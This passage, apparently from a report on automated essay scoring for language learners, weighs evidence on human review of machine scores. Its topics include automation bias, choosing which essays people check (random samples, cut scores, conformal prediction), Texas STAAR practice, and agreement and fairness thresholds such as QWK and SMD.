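A 2026 conference abstract, *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, reports a far larger apparent benefit from human involvement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of oversight. GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence, using a rubric and scored examples. Its agreement with human raters, corrected for chance, was between 0.731 and 0.754 in three batches. It fell to −0.051, no better than guessing, when the researchers removed both human oversight and the context from the instructions.

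The study changed both things at once, so its result can't show how much either one mattered. The missing context could explain the whole collapse, since a model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones without being given what the students had to evaluate. The writing was also about science, and the raters judged reasoning about evidence, not language ability.

### What teachers do when they see the machine's score

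Two biases can make a reviewer leave a wrong score unchanged. One is automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, which the EU's AI Act warns about. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) notes that relying too much on a tool can lead people into errors even when the tool is usually accurate. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, whether it came from a machine or a person.

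The experiment closest to ordinary L2 marking had encouraging results. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), five experienced teachers and ten trainee teachers with no marking experience first worked alone, marking 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students on a scale of 0 to 20. They then saw a machine's score, its confidence in that score and an explanation, and could change their marks. Xiao and colleagues measured agreement with the essays' original marks, which experienced teachers had given.

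| Who marked | QWK alone | QWK after seeing the machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Machine | 0.73 | – |

Both groups moved their scores towards the machine's and closer to the original marks. The trainees' improvement was statistically significant, but the experienced teachers' was not, and there were only five of them. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the machine raised the trainees to the level of experts, because the remaining gap between 0.66 and 0.71 was not significant. With groups this small, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the gap had closed.

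Trainees with the machine's help scored the 50 essays less accurately than the machine alone. Experienced teachers with its help were slightly more accurate than the machine alone, at 0.77 against 0.73, which supports keeping a person involved if that person is an expert.

Some of the gain may have come from the study's design. Everyone looked at the essays a second time, and a second look might improve marks even without a machine. The machine had also been trained on other essays in the same collection, so the markers could see from its scores how strict the original teachers had been. A new marker who moves towards those scores will agree more closely with the original marks, even if she has not judged the individual essays any better.

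Xiao and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the machine is badly wrong, though they say unreliable feedback might mislead markers. Goulas and colleagues did test this, in the experiment on Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's answers to a short exercise in their subject and a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always wrong, and the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Teachers could work this out from a list showing which of the five parts of the answer were correct. They then gave their own mark.

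| Fair mark | Mark shown | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark, and one who corrected it fully would match the fair mark. On average, the teachers corrected only about half of the error when the mark they were shown was too harsh, and less than half when it was too generous, even though they could practically read the answer off the list.

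Goulas and colleagues found that the label made a difference for the harsh mark but no significant difference for the generous one. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, those who thought the harsh mark came from an AI ended up 0.3 points further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. That is 22 per cent of the average gap with the colleague's label. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by only 0.2 points.

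For learners, an uncorrected harsh mark is the worse of the two mistakes, and Kucia and colleagues found that LLMs tend to mark grammar and conventions too harshly. Still, the extra effect of the AI label was small compared with the effect of showing a wrong mark at all. A colleague's wrong mark was almost as hard to correct, so a school that worried only about excessive trust in computers would miss most of the problem.

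The experiment had no group that marked without seeing a score, so it can't show exactly how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. Some teachers may simply dislike giving a 2 to a pupil who has tried. The teachers were also answering a survey in return for a half-euro donation to charity, and their marks didn't affect any real pupil.

Teachers could defer to the machine either more or less when they mark essays. An essay has no list of right answers, so a teacher has less basis for disputing the machine's score. But a language teacher may trust her own judgement of an essay more than she trusts a five-item checklist. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025) registers an experiment with the missing comparison, in which teachers mark with no AI score, with a score alone, or with a score and a rationale. Its planned end date was January 2026.

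Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the AI label mainly to teachers who saw the AI as competent and as responsible for its decisions. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about these opinions after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers generally rated the AI grader as less able than the human one. The teachers' willingness to let AI grade averaged only −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5, yet they still left the wrong mark partly in place.

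The effect also appeared mainly among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that a school can solve the problem by choosing the teachers keenest on technology as reviewers.

Experience seems to help a little in judging tutoring, a task related to essay scoring. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment in which tutors and people recruited online judged tutoring, some of them with AI suggestions. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. When the AI gave only its answer, tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of those questions and the others on 76 per cent. When it also gave its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. A persuasive explanation may therefore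 reduce the advantage of using an expert.

### Marking before looking

The standard remedy is to hide the machine's score until the teacher has decided on her own. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* recommends this order to limit both automation bias and anchoring. Xiao and colleagues also used it, so their teachers had their own opinions to defend when they saw the machine's score.

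Even then, a teacher can move her mark towards the machine's score once she sees it. The experienced teachers' marks became more alike after they saw the machine's scores. Xiao and colleagues treat this as an improvement in consistency, and it may be, but the marks would also become more alike if the teachers had all moved towards the same wrong score. An exam board can avoid the problem by recording the rater's first mark and averaging it with the machine's, without asking the rater to reconsider. This is possible in Massachusetts, where each tenth-grader's essay gets one human score and one machine score.

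Olivos and colleagues suggest that a teacher who marks alone could use the machine as a "second grader" to look for inconsistencies in her marks. They had three instructors mark 70 handwritten sociology exams, then ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times on each answer and averaged the results. The models tended to give higher marks than the instructors. To find answers worth rechecking, the researchers calculated the usual gap between the model's score and the instructor's, then picked out the answers whose gap was far from it.

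In an invented example, a machine marks on average 0.3 points below a teacher, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 95 per cent of the gaps should then lie between −1.3 and +0.7. If the machine scores an essay a point above the teacher's mark, she rereads it, but a machine score a point below hers is within the normal range. She doesn't need to see the other scores, so they can't influence her. The comparison also helps catch mistakes she makes when tired, which reviewing the machine's marks wouldn't do.

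### How much time is left to save

Marking each essay before seeing the machine's mark takes the teacher longer, because she does work the machine was supposed to take over. Suppose she has 90 essays of 300 words each, reads 200 words a minute, and spends one minute deciding on a mark and three minutes writing comments. If the machine drafts the comments, she needs one minute to check them. If it also proposes the mark, she checks both in that minute.

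| How she marks | Time for 90 essays |
|---|---|
| No machine | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| Decides the mark first, then checks drafted comments | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| Reads each essay with the machine's mark in view | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Approves the marks without reading | A few minutes |

In this example, the safer order takes an hour and a half longer than reading with the mark in view, but still saves three hours. Most of the saving comes from the comments. The saving would be smaller for a teacher who writes few comments or rewrites most of what the machine drafts.

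Classroom reports of time savings vary. A Missouri teacher told Education Week (2025) that AI had cut their feedback time by about half, while students got more chances to revise. In the science-writing study, the AI procedure reduced total working hours, but transcribing the students' work used up part of the saving. The experienced teachers in Xiao and colleagues' study rated the efficiency of working with the machine at 4.4 out of 5. But they had already marked every essay once before the machine's scores appeared, so the rating is their opinion about future use, not a measurement of time saved.

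Texas estimates that scoring its state exam essays by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, and delay results, Menchaca reports. The state has an interest in defending its system, but its estimate shows that reading every essay once would use up money that could pay for second readings of the doubtful ones.

### A contrary case from comparative judgement

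Some researchers think machine judgements are already about as good as a teacher's. No More Marking, a British organisation, runs writing assessments for schools by comparative judgement, in which judges decide which of two pieces of writing is better. A statistical model turns many such decisions into a scale. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that after a trial of AI judges, the organisation called them a viable and time-saving alternative for many kinds of school assessment.

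In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) report evidence from their first year of using AI judges. Two people agree on which of two pieces of creative writing is better about 85 per cent of the time, and the AI agrees with people 82 to 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. When they split schools between human and AI judges, pupils' results in one session predicted their results in the next about equally well in both groups.

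In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, a teacher finished her share of the judging in under 20 minutes. One of the organisation's staff, a former English teacher, estimated that traditional marking of the same quality would have taken at least four hours. The teacher said it went quickly because she had already read her students' drafts, and that judging an exam by students she didn't know would take longer.

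Christodoulou and Wheadon work for the organisation that sells these assessments, and their figures come from its own data. The writing comes from schoolchildren in general, not specifically L2 learners. The percentages also depend on which pairs the judges see, because almost everyone agrees when one piece is far better than the other. A machine could do well on those pairs and still be poor at deciding whether an essay belongs just above or just below a cut score.

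Their most useful finding is about the largest disagreements, which Christodoulou reviews after every assessment. She reports that most come from a person pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. She has a reason to favor that explanation, and typed essays have no handwriting to misread, but the finding fits other evidence that human markers make careless mistakes.

Christodoulou still wants people among the judges, because pupils should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate. That is a reason for people to set the standard, but not for a person's mark to always override the machine's. If a teacher can always overrule the machine, some of her changes will replace an accurate score with a mistaken one. When the two marks are far apart, having another person read the essay without seeing either mark is safer. The TOEFL did much the same in 2006, though its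 first two markers were both human.

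## Which essays should a person check?

Few testing programmes can pay people to read every essay, so most have to choose which ones people check. With the same number of readers, a good choice can remove more than twice as many scoring errors as a poor one.

Suppose a machine scores N essays and gets a share e of them wrong, meaning that careful raters would give a different score. People read some of the essays, and those essays contain a share s of all the wrong scores. When a reader meets a wrong score, she corrects it with probability d. The number of wrong scores left is

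N × e × (1 − s × d)

For illustration, the table assumes 10,000 essays and an error rate e of 0.22, about how often Gayed's model and the ETS raters put a TOEFL essay in different bands. The machine therefore makes 2,200 errors.

| Essays that people read | s | d | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 2,200 |
| A random quarter | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1,760 |
| A quarter chosen so that it holds 60% of the errors | 0.60 | 0.8 | 1,144 |
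| All of them, carefully | 1 | 0.8 | 440 |
| All of them, in a hurry | 1 | 0.3 | 1,540 |

Reading every essay is best only if the readers have time to do it properly. Automation bias can also lower d, even for a reader who takes her time.

The formula leaves out the correct scores that readers wrongly change. If they change one correct score in twenty, carefully reading all the essays leaves 440 old errors and adds 390 new ones. Reading only the well-chosen quarter adds 59.

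### Random samples

A random sample contains about the same share of the errors as of the essays, so checking it corrects few of them. Its purpose is to measure the error rate, e. If people read 400 of the 10,000 essays and find 88 wrong scores, the error rate is about 22 per cent, give or take 4 points. They have corrected about 70 of the 2,200 errors. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of essays, so 400 essays would measure the error rate almost as well for a million.

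The error rate in a random sample of essays can be used to estimate the error rate in the rest. Every other method picks essays for a reason that may be connected with error, so its error rate doesn't apply to the others. A random sample also turns up mistakes that nobody thought to look for.

A random sample gives an imprecise error rate for small groups. If one writer in eleven speaks Korean, a sample of 400 contains about 36 Korean speakers, and the error rate for their essays is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. To check fairness, a programme has to draw extra essays from each language group.

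### Cut scores, odd responses and appeals

Scoring errors near a cut score do the most harm because they are the most likely to change a decision. Suppose a university requires a 4 and the machine's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. An essay scored 3 deserves a 4 only if the machine scored it at least two standard deviations too low, which happens to only about 2 per cent of scores. People who read the essays scored 3.5 and 4 will therefore find most of the errors that change a decision. They need to read both groups, because rereading only the failures leaves the undeserved passes in place. This method misses the occasional huge error far from the cut, and it doesn't help when no decision depends on a cut score.

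A programme can also send unusual responses to people, such as essays that are very short, copied from the question or full of words missing from the scoring model's training data, because the model never learned to score them well. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, the French study, found a relationship between the programs' scoring errors and the number of vocabulary errors in an essay, so that number could be another signal. None of these rules will catch a well-filled template or an essay by GPT-4o, because both look like ordinary good writing.

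Appeals let learners choose which essays a person checks. They work best for errors that are obvious to a learner or school, but learners don't appeal scores that are too high, and the Texas rescoring requests show how much appeals depend on who can pay.

### How a system estimates its own confidence

Most scoring models calculate a probability for each possible score. If a model gives a 3 a probability of 0.55 and a 4 a probability of 0.38, it reports a 3 with low confidence. These probabilities are often too high. A programme can check them against human-scored essays, and if scores with a probability of 0.9 are right only 75 per cent of the time, it can adjust the probabilities.

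Another method is to score the essay several times with an LLM and measure the spread. Five identical scores count as high confidence, and a mixture of 3s and 4s as low. Asking the LLM how sure it is takes the least computation.

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of scores with a guaranteed hit rate. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces it to Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators in the 1990s. For a hit rate of 90 per cent, it works like this:

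1. Take 1,000 human-scored essays that the model did not train on.
2. For each essay, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the human score. A large result means that the model thought the human score unlikely.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take the 901st. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new essay, list every score whose result would be 0.70 or less, which means every score with a probability of at least 0.30.

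In the example above, the set contains both 3 and 4, so a person should read the essay. If the model had given the 3 a probability of 0.92, the set would contain only the 3, and the score could be used without a person reading the essay.

The guarantee holds because a new essay of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling in one of the first 901.

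The 1,000 essays and the new ones are "of the same kind" only if they are as alike as if someone had shuffled them together. A new essay question, a different population of learners or a change in how people mark could break the guarantee. The 90 per cent is also an average over all essays. If the set contained the human score for 80 per cent of Korean speakers' essays and 91 per cent of everyone else's, and Korean speakers wrote one essay in eleven, the overall rate would still be 90 per cent.

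### How well confidence finds the errors

The most useful test on L2 essays is *Beyond the Score* (2025). Karim, Wang and Yuan fine-tuned two small open-weight LLMs and used conformal prediction to give each essay a set of likely bands, with a target of including the human band 90 per cent of the time. On 1,815 TOEFL essays, the better model's top choice matched the human band 77 per cent of the time. Its sets included the human band 89 per cent of the time and averaged 1.29 bands.

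The model got 23 of every 100 essays wrong. For 12 of those, the set included the right band alongside the wrong one, so the essay would have gone to a person. For the other 11, the set did not include the right band. Almost all of these sets must have contained only one wrong band, because models of this kind rarely miss by two bands. At most 29 essays in 100 had more than one band in the set, so having a person read them would catch just over half of the errors.

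That is much better than checking a random 29 per cent. With 10,000 essays and d at 0.8, it would leave about 1,340 of 2,300 errors, compared with about 1,770 for the random check.

The task is easy with only three bands. On American school essays with 11 possible scores, the same model's sets held 2.81 scores on average, so most essays would have gone to a person. On Cambridge exam essays, the smaller model's sets averaged 2.30 of the three bands, so they ruled out very little. Karim and colleagues say that the hit rate stayed within one percentage point of 90 per cent on every collection, but their results for the Cambridge essays are 88 and 95 per cent.

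Disagreement between repeated runs is a worse guide to which essays need checking. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open-weight LLMs each judge five times whether a science answer met a rubric item. All five runs agreed in 89.5 per cent of cases, but the majority verdict was right only about 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Even if the majority was wrong in every split vote, a person who checked only the split votes would miss at least half of the errors.

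Asking the LLMs how sure they were gave better estimates of their accuracy than repeated runs did, at a fifth of the cost, but their stated confidence still differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. The larger models could mark 31 per cent of one set of short answers without a person while keeping errors to one in ten, but only 4 per cent of long chemistry answers, which are closer to essays.

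Combining several signals helps identify the answers a person should check. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, combined an LLM's stated confidence, its probabilities and the agreement between its runs. They also grouped answers with similar meanings and measured how often human marks differed within a group. An open-weight LLM graded 70.4 per cent of short science answers correctly. When people graded the least certain 40 per cent, the LLM was right on about 90 per cent of the rest. These figures imply that the 40 per cent contained about four-fifths of the LLM's errors.

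A scoring system's confidence may not show which essays a person should check. Hundreds of pupils give nearly the same short answer to a science question, but essays rarely fall into groups that similar. *Automated Grading and Professional Accounting Education* (2026) examined more than 15,000 long essays from a professional accounting exam and found that the system's confidence index was of little practical use for predicting which scores were right. Serious failures were rare and came mostly from particular tasks, so in that exam it would have made sense to choose which essays to check by the question they answered.

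Even with a stronger model, it is still difficult to choose what a person should check. In *What a difference two years make*, Kortemeyer (2026) had GPT-6 Astra mark 252 handwritten physics exams and flag parts for human review. This left 62.8 per cent of the marking decisions with the AI. On those, its totals followed the teaching assistants' more closely, with an R² (the share of variation that a straight line explains) of 0.980, against 0.937 for the whole exam. Part of that gain may come from the calculation, because the amount of accepted work differed between students and raised or lowered both totals together. Kortemeyer also points out that the model's reasons for flagging were opaque and that a flag does not give a probability of error.

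One of his earlier systems transcribed each student's handwriting once and then scored the transcription ten times, so a transcription error could lead all ten runs to the same wrong score. Leaving out the exams whose scores varied most barely improved agreement with the assistants.

Reviewing only the essays with uncertain scores can miss systematic errors. A model's uncertainty is highest when an essay falls between two scores, as many do. But if the model has learned to mark Korean speakers too low, or to reward padded paragraphs, it can do so every time with high confidence. People can find these errors only by reading some high-confidence essays, so a programme that reviews uncertain essays also needs to review a random sample.

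### How Texas does it

Texas combines most of these methods. People score at least 25 per cent of the written answers in its STAAR exams, according to the Texas Education Agency. The state's 2024 study, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, covers 9.7 million answers on reading and English exams, including 3.2 million essays. Each essay could earn up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions such as spelling and grammar.

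The engine scored every essay, but some also went to human raters, who did not see its scores. Two raters normally read each of these essays, and their score replaced the engine's. The agreement figures in the table are for ideas, averaged over the eight essay questions.

| What happened to the essay | Share of essays | Engine matched human score exactly | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read it as part of a random sample | 9.0% | 54% | 0.88 |
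| People read it because the engine had low confidence | 16.5% | 38% | 0.66 |
| Experts read it because it was unusual | 3.7% | – | – |
| It got an automatic zero | about 10% | – | – |
| It kept the engine's score | about 61% | – | – |

In Texas, people check the tenth of essays that the engine scores with the least confidence. The share in the table is higher because the state trained the engine twice, first on older essays and then on some of that spring's random sample, and people read any essay that either version put in its lowest tenth. The cut-off depends on how essays rank by confidence, not on how often the engine is wrong, so the engine would send people about a tenth of the essays however accurate its scores were.

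The low-confidence essays were harder for the engine. But they made up about 19 per cent of the essays scored by the ordinary rubric, and the agency's figures imply that they accounted for only about 25 per cent of the disagreements on ideas. They accounted for about a third of the disagreements of two points or more. Even with the random sample added, more than half of these larger disagreements must have been in essays that no person read. Many of these disagreements may not have been engine errors, since a second pair of raters would also have disagreed with the first pair on some essays.

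Low-confidence essays are also harder for people to mark. Two human raters gave the same mark for ideas to 64 per cent of the random sample but 54 per cent of the low-confidence essays. A reader is therefore less likely to mark low-confidence essays correctly, so d falls as s rises. If d were 0.6 rather than 0.8 in the well-chosen quarter of the first table, 1,408 errors would remain instead of 1,144, still fewer than with the random quarter.

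The random sample corrected more errors than the formula suggests, because the state retrained the engine on part of it and then rescored all the essays. The sample also made it possible to check the engine's scoring of English learners, who wrote between a fifth and a quarter of the sampled essays. The engine agreed with human raters about as well on their essays as on other pupils', and its average scores for them were very slightly higher than the raters'. Those averages could hide unfairness at particular score levels, as averages did for the invented Groups A and B.

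The automatic zeros are the weakest part of the design. The engine gave a zero to essays for reasons such as having eight words or fewer, copying at least 80 per cent of their text from the passage or question, or being mainly in Spanish. Almost 16 per cent of third-grade essays received one. The random sample seems to have left these essays out, so we can't tell from the study how many of the zeros were wrong. A blank answer plainly deserves a zero, but a learner who borrows heavily from the passage might deserve a point.

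Schools may not have known which responses people review. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024), a teachers' guide from the regional education service centre ESC Region 13, says that two trained people score each response that is too short, copied or in another language. But the agency's study lists all three among the codes that people do not review.

By contrast, experts gave zero to nearly all the essays with many words the engine didn't recognize. The agency is considering whether to stop sending these essays to people. That would save expert time, but about 3 per cent of the 1,868 third-grade essays in this group, or some 50, got at least a point for ideas.

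Since then, Texas has also begun rescoring the essays of pupils who are one point short of the next level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rescoring by hand on some reading exams from 2027–28, but the state started with the December 2025 tests, according to its notice *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

The rescoring band is narrow compared with the errors it has to catch. In the random sample, the engine's score for ideas alone differed from the raters' by two or more points on about one essay in ten. A pupil who loses two points this way and ends up two points short of the next level will not get an automatic rescore. A pupil who is one point above a level because the engine scored the essay too high will not get one either.

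### One teacher and 120 essays

Suppose a teacher has 120 essays of about 300 words, each with a machine's mark from 1 to 5, and a 3 moves a learner up to the next class. Reading an essay and deciding on a mark takes her two and a half minutes, so all 120 would take five hours. If she has only two, she could read them in this order:

1. Twenty essays drawn at random, which she marks before she looks at any of the machine's marks.
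2. The essays that the machine scored within half a point of the 3, on both sides.
3. The essays whose machine mark is at least a point away from what the learner usually gets.
4. The essays that are very short, off topic or unlike the learner's earlier writing.
5. If there is time, the essays to which the chatbot gives different marks when she runs it again.

Repeated runs come last because agreement between them proves so little.

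For each essay she checks, the teacher should record why she chose it, her own mark, the machine's mark, the final mark and the reason for any change. She should also record the essay question, the model's version and the instructions she gave it. Texas records some of this when it automatically rescores essays. *Additional STAAR Reports* describes a comparison report that lists each pupil's original and new scores.

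Why a teacher chose each essay matters most when she counts the errors. Suppose she reads 43 of 120 essays, 20 picked at random and 23 because they looked doubtful. The machine's mark is wrong on 4 of the random essays and 10 of the doubtful ones. The combined error rate of 33 per cent is too high for the whole set, because she chose more than half of the essays for being doubtful. The random essays alone give an estimate of 20 per cent, or about 24 of the 120. She has found 14 errors, so about 10 are probably left among the 77 essays she hasn't read.

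That estimate is rough because it comes from only 20 random essays. The true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent. If she does the same with five sets of essays, using the same model and instructions, she will have 100 random essays and a margin of about 8 points either way.

She should read the other 77 essays if the machine mark on even one of the random essays is off by two points and her other checks would not have picked that essay. One such essay in twenty suggests about four more among the 77.

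## What evidence would justify letting the machine decide alone?

High agreement with human markers isn't enough to justify removing them. A school or test body should ask for evidence in the order below, because a failure at one step usually makes the later steps pointless.

| Step | Evidence | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two or more independent human scores for the same essays | Raters disagree so much that nobody can tell a good system from a poor one |
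| 2 | Agreement between machine and raters on questions the system didn't train on | The machine matches raters clearly less well than they match each other |
| 3 | The same comparison for each first language at each score level | One group gets lower marks than others with the same human score |
| 4 | Scores on other tasks and days, and other measures of the learners' writing | The machine's scores relate to these less closely than human scores do |
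| 5 | The number of decisions the machine would change | More learners land on the wrong side of the cut score than under human marking |
| 6 | A local trial in which the machine's scores don't count | The system does worse than in the published studies |
| 7 | A plan for monitoring, stopping and appeals | Nobody has the authority, or the raters, to take over |

### The usual thresholds

Many testing programmes take their limits from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. The three worked at ETS. They want to know whether a system scores what the test sets out to measure, agrees with human scores, relates sensibly to independent measures and holds up across tasks and test forms. They also want to know how it affects test takers, including particular groups. The best-known numbers concern agreement:

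- The QWK or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- The machine–human figure should be no more than 0.10 below the human–human one.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score (the SMD).

The Texas Education Agency evaluates its essay engine by exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and the standardised mean difference (SMD) between machine and human scores. Testing programmes also calculate the SMD for subgroups, often with a tighter limit such as 0.10. In *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, Ormerod (2025), who works for the testing company Cambium, calculates it for groups that include English learners because he thinks automation can worsen existing biases against these groups.

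Such a check is unreliable for small groups. In Ormerod's test set of 10,402 American school essays, English learners wrote 914, and American Indian and Alaska Native pupils wrote 73. If the gaps between machine and human scores had a standard deviation 0.7 times that of the human scores, the SMD for the English learners would be uncertain by about 0.05 either way. For the 73 essays, it would be uncertain by 0.16, which is more than the limit.

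The 0.70 threshold is based on the square of the correlation between machine and human scores, which measures how much of their variation they share. A machine at the threshold accounts for about half (0.70² = 0.49) of the variation in human scores, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. Half is a convenient round number that wasn't derived from how many learners would get the wrong result.

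The other two limits catch faults that the first one misses. If two raters agree with each other at 0.90 and the machine agrees with them at 0.75, the machine meets the first limit but not the second. A machine that ranks essays well but marks everyone harshly can meet both and still fail on the SMD.

Researchers still use these thresholds. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* treats agreement of 0.70 as acceptable and 0.80 as strong. Buyers should look for the figure rather than the adjective, because *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows another common convention that calls anything from 0.60 to 0.80 "substantial". Under that convention, a system at 0.62 would have substantial agreement but still fall below the 0.70 threshold.

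### What the thresholds leave out

Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, so meeting them justifies using a system as a second rater. If the system scores an essay two points too low, a human rater's different score can lead to another reading, but the low score stands if the machine decides alone.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the quality of the human scores. On the ELLIPSE learner essays, two raters agree at a QWK of 0.501, and Uto calculates that one more human rater would reach only about 0.577 against their average. A trained person would therefore fail the 0.70 test. The rule about a loss of 0.10 is too lenient when raters agree this poorly, because a machine could satisfy it on these essays with a QWK of 0.41. A programme therefore has to check its raters before it checks the machine.

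Uto's figure of 0.577 is a fairer target than 0.70 for a machine that replaces one rater of these essays. But a test body can't use it to judge whether one rater is good enough for the decision.

QWK also doesn't account for the decision a score is used to make. *Beyond Holistic Scores* points out that QWK's fixed penalty doesn't necessarily reflect what the rubric means or what matters in teaching. Confusing a 2 with a 3 counts as much as confusing a 4 with a 5, even if a university requires a score above 4 and only the second mistake would change an applicant's offer.

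Different statistics can give conflicting results. Casabianca and colleagues found a test item with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both of which would pass easily. But its PRMSE was only 0.25, meaning that the machine predicted the true scores poorly. Noise may explain part of such a conflict, because only 568 of the 11,532 test takers in their main data had the two human scores that PRMSE requires.

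PRMSE has no widely accepted threshold. To find one, Casabianca and colleagues deliberately worsened the machine's scores on one writing task in an English test for schoolchildren and recalculated the test results. The task was worth 2 of 43 points, so even bad scoring could change a child's total only a little. They conclude that the right limit depends on the length and stakes of the test. On the new TOEFL, half of the writing section's raw points come from judgements of free writing, so similar errors would distort scores there much more.

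### Gayed's model against the thresholds

Gayed's fine-tuned model passes the main test, a QWK of at least 0.70, with a score of 0.702. With 12,100 essays, that figure is uncertain by about 0.01 either way, so the model's true agreement could be just below 0.70. Its QWK was below 0.70 on four of the eight essay questions. Outsiders cannot run the second test, because the public TOEFL collection has only one final band for each essay, not the separate raters' scores.

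The model does very well on the overall standardized mean difference (SMD). Counting the low, medium and high bands as 1, 2 and 3, its average is only about 0.015 standard deviations below the raters'. The averages are this close because the model placed 1,285 essays too high and 1,402 too low, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

Those errors would block high-stakes use. If a college required a score of 2.5, the bottom of the medium band, and relied on the model, it would admit 564 of the 1,330 writers (42 per cent) whom the raters had put below that score, even though only 7 per cent of all 12,100 decisions would be wrong.

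Checking QWK by first language would not reveal the unfairness. Only two of the 11 language groups reached 0.70, Turkish speakers at 0.706 and Korean speakers at 0.703. Yet the model placed Korean writers lower within each band than almost any other group. German writers, whom it favoured most, had the lowest QWK.

A separate SMD for each language could miss the problem too. Among Japanese speakers, the model scored 84 low-band essays too high and 91 of the 188 high-band essays a band too low, and these errors almost cancel out. It also misplaced 55 medium-band essays. Whichever direction those errors went, the SMD on the three bands would lie between −0.09 and +0.07, inside even the tighter limit of 0.10. The third step in the table therefore requires a comparison at each score level.

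Gayed's offset of −0.34 for Korean speakers looks like an SMD but isn't one, so it shouldn't be compared with the limit of 0.15. An SMD subtracts the average human score from the average machine score. Gayed had no exact human scores, so he subtracted the model's own average for the band. If the model marked everyone half a point lower, every SMD would fall, but his offsets would stay the same.

The units also differ. Gayed divided by the spread of scores within a band, which is narrower than the spread across the whole scale, so the same gap in points gives a larger number. His figures imply that one unit is a little under 0.6 points. If all the scores together had a standard deviation of 0.8, an offset of −0.34 would become about −0.24, and it would still compare Korean speakers with other writers, not with the raters' marks. Liu, Qi and Lu's fine-tuned GPT-3.5 has proper SMDs by first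 language, and its +0.29 for German speakers is almost twice the limit.

### Building a case for the decision

Testers use the term "validity argument" for the full case for using a score. The argument has to connect a learner's essay to the score, the score to how she would do on other tasks and days, that performance to her writing outside the test, and her writing outside the test to the decision. Agreement between the machine and human raters supports only the first connection.

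For the second connection, a programme needs learners who have written more than once. *Validation of Automated Scores of TOEFL iBT Tasks*, an ETS study, reports that e-rater's scores for the same person were more consistent from one essay question to another than those of individual human raters. This is an advantage for the machine, but software can also be consistent by rewarding the same irrelevant feature every time.

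The programme also has to test each type of task. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, built and evaluated models for both of the TOEFL's writing tasks at the time, an opinion essay and a response to a text and a lecture. A system could be good at judging opinion essays but bad at noticing that a learner had misunderstood the lecture.

Evidence from outside the test can show whether the machine measures writing or something close to it. In the TOEFL study, human and e-rater scores correlated moderately, and about equally, with other indicators of the test takers' writing ability. A moderate correlation is acceptable because one timed essay is a small sample and the outside indicators have errors of their own, so the machine needs to do about as well as human raters.

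In an invented example of failure, a machine passes the agreement test because its scores correlate at 0.80 with human scores. Human scores correlate at 0.50 with lecturers' ratings of the same students' coursework and at 0.60 with a multiple-choice grammar test. The machine's scores correlate at 0.40 with the coursework ratings and at 0.75 with the grammar test, so they mostly reflect what the grammar test already measures.

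The last connection requires a count of decisions. If half of the candidates pass and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of candidates who would pass with one marker and fail with the other is

arccos(r) / π

where r is the correlation between the two markers' scores and the angle is in radians.

| Correlation between machine and rater | Candidates with a different result |
|---|---|
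| 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

A machine at the usual threshold would therefore change one result in four. Many of those changes would correct the rater's mistakes, and two raters who correlate at 0.75 would also disagree about 23 per cent of the candidates. To find out whether the machine or the rater is right, a programme needs essays that many people have scored. It can then count the wrong decisions that the machine and a single rater each make on essays near the programme's cut score.

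### The French certification study

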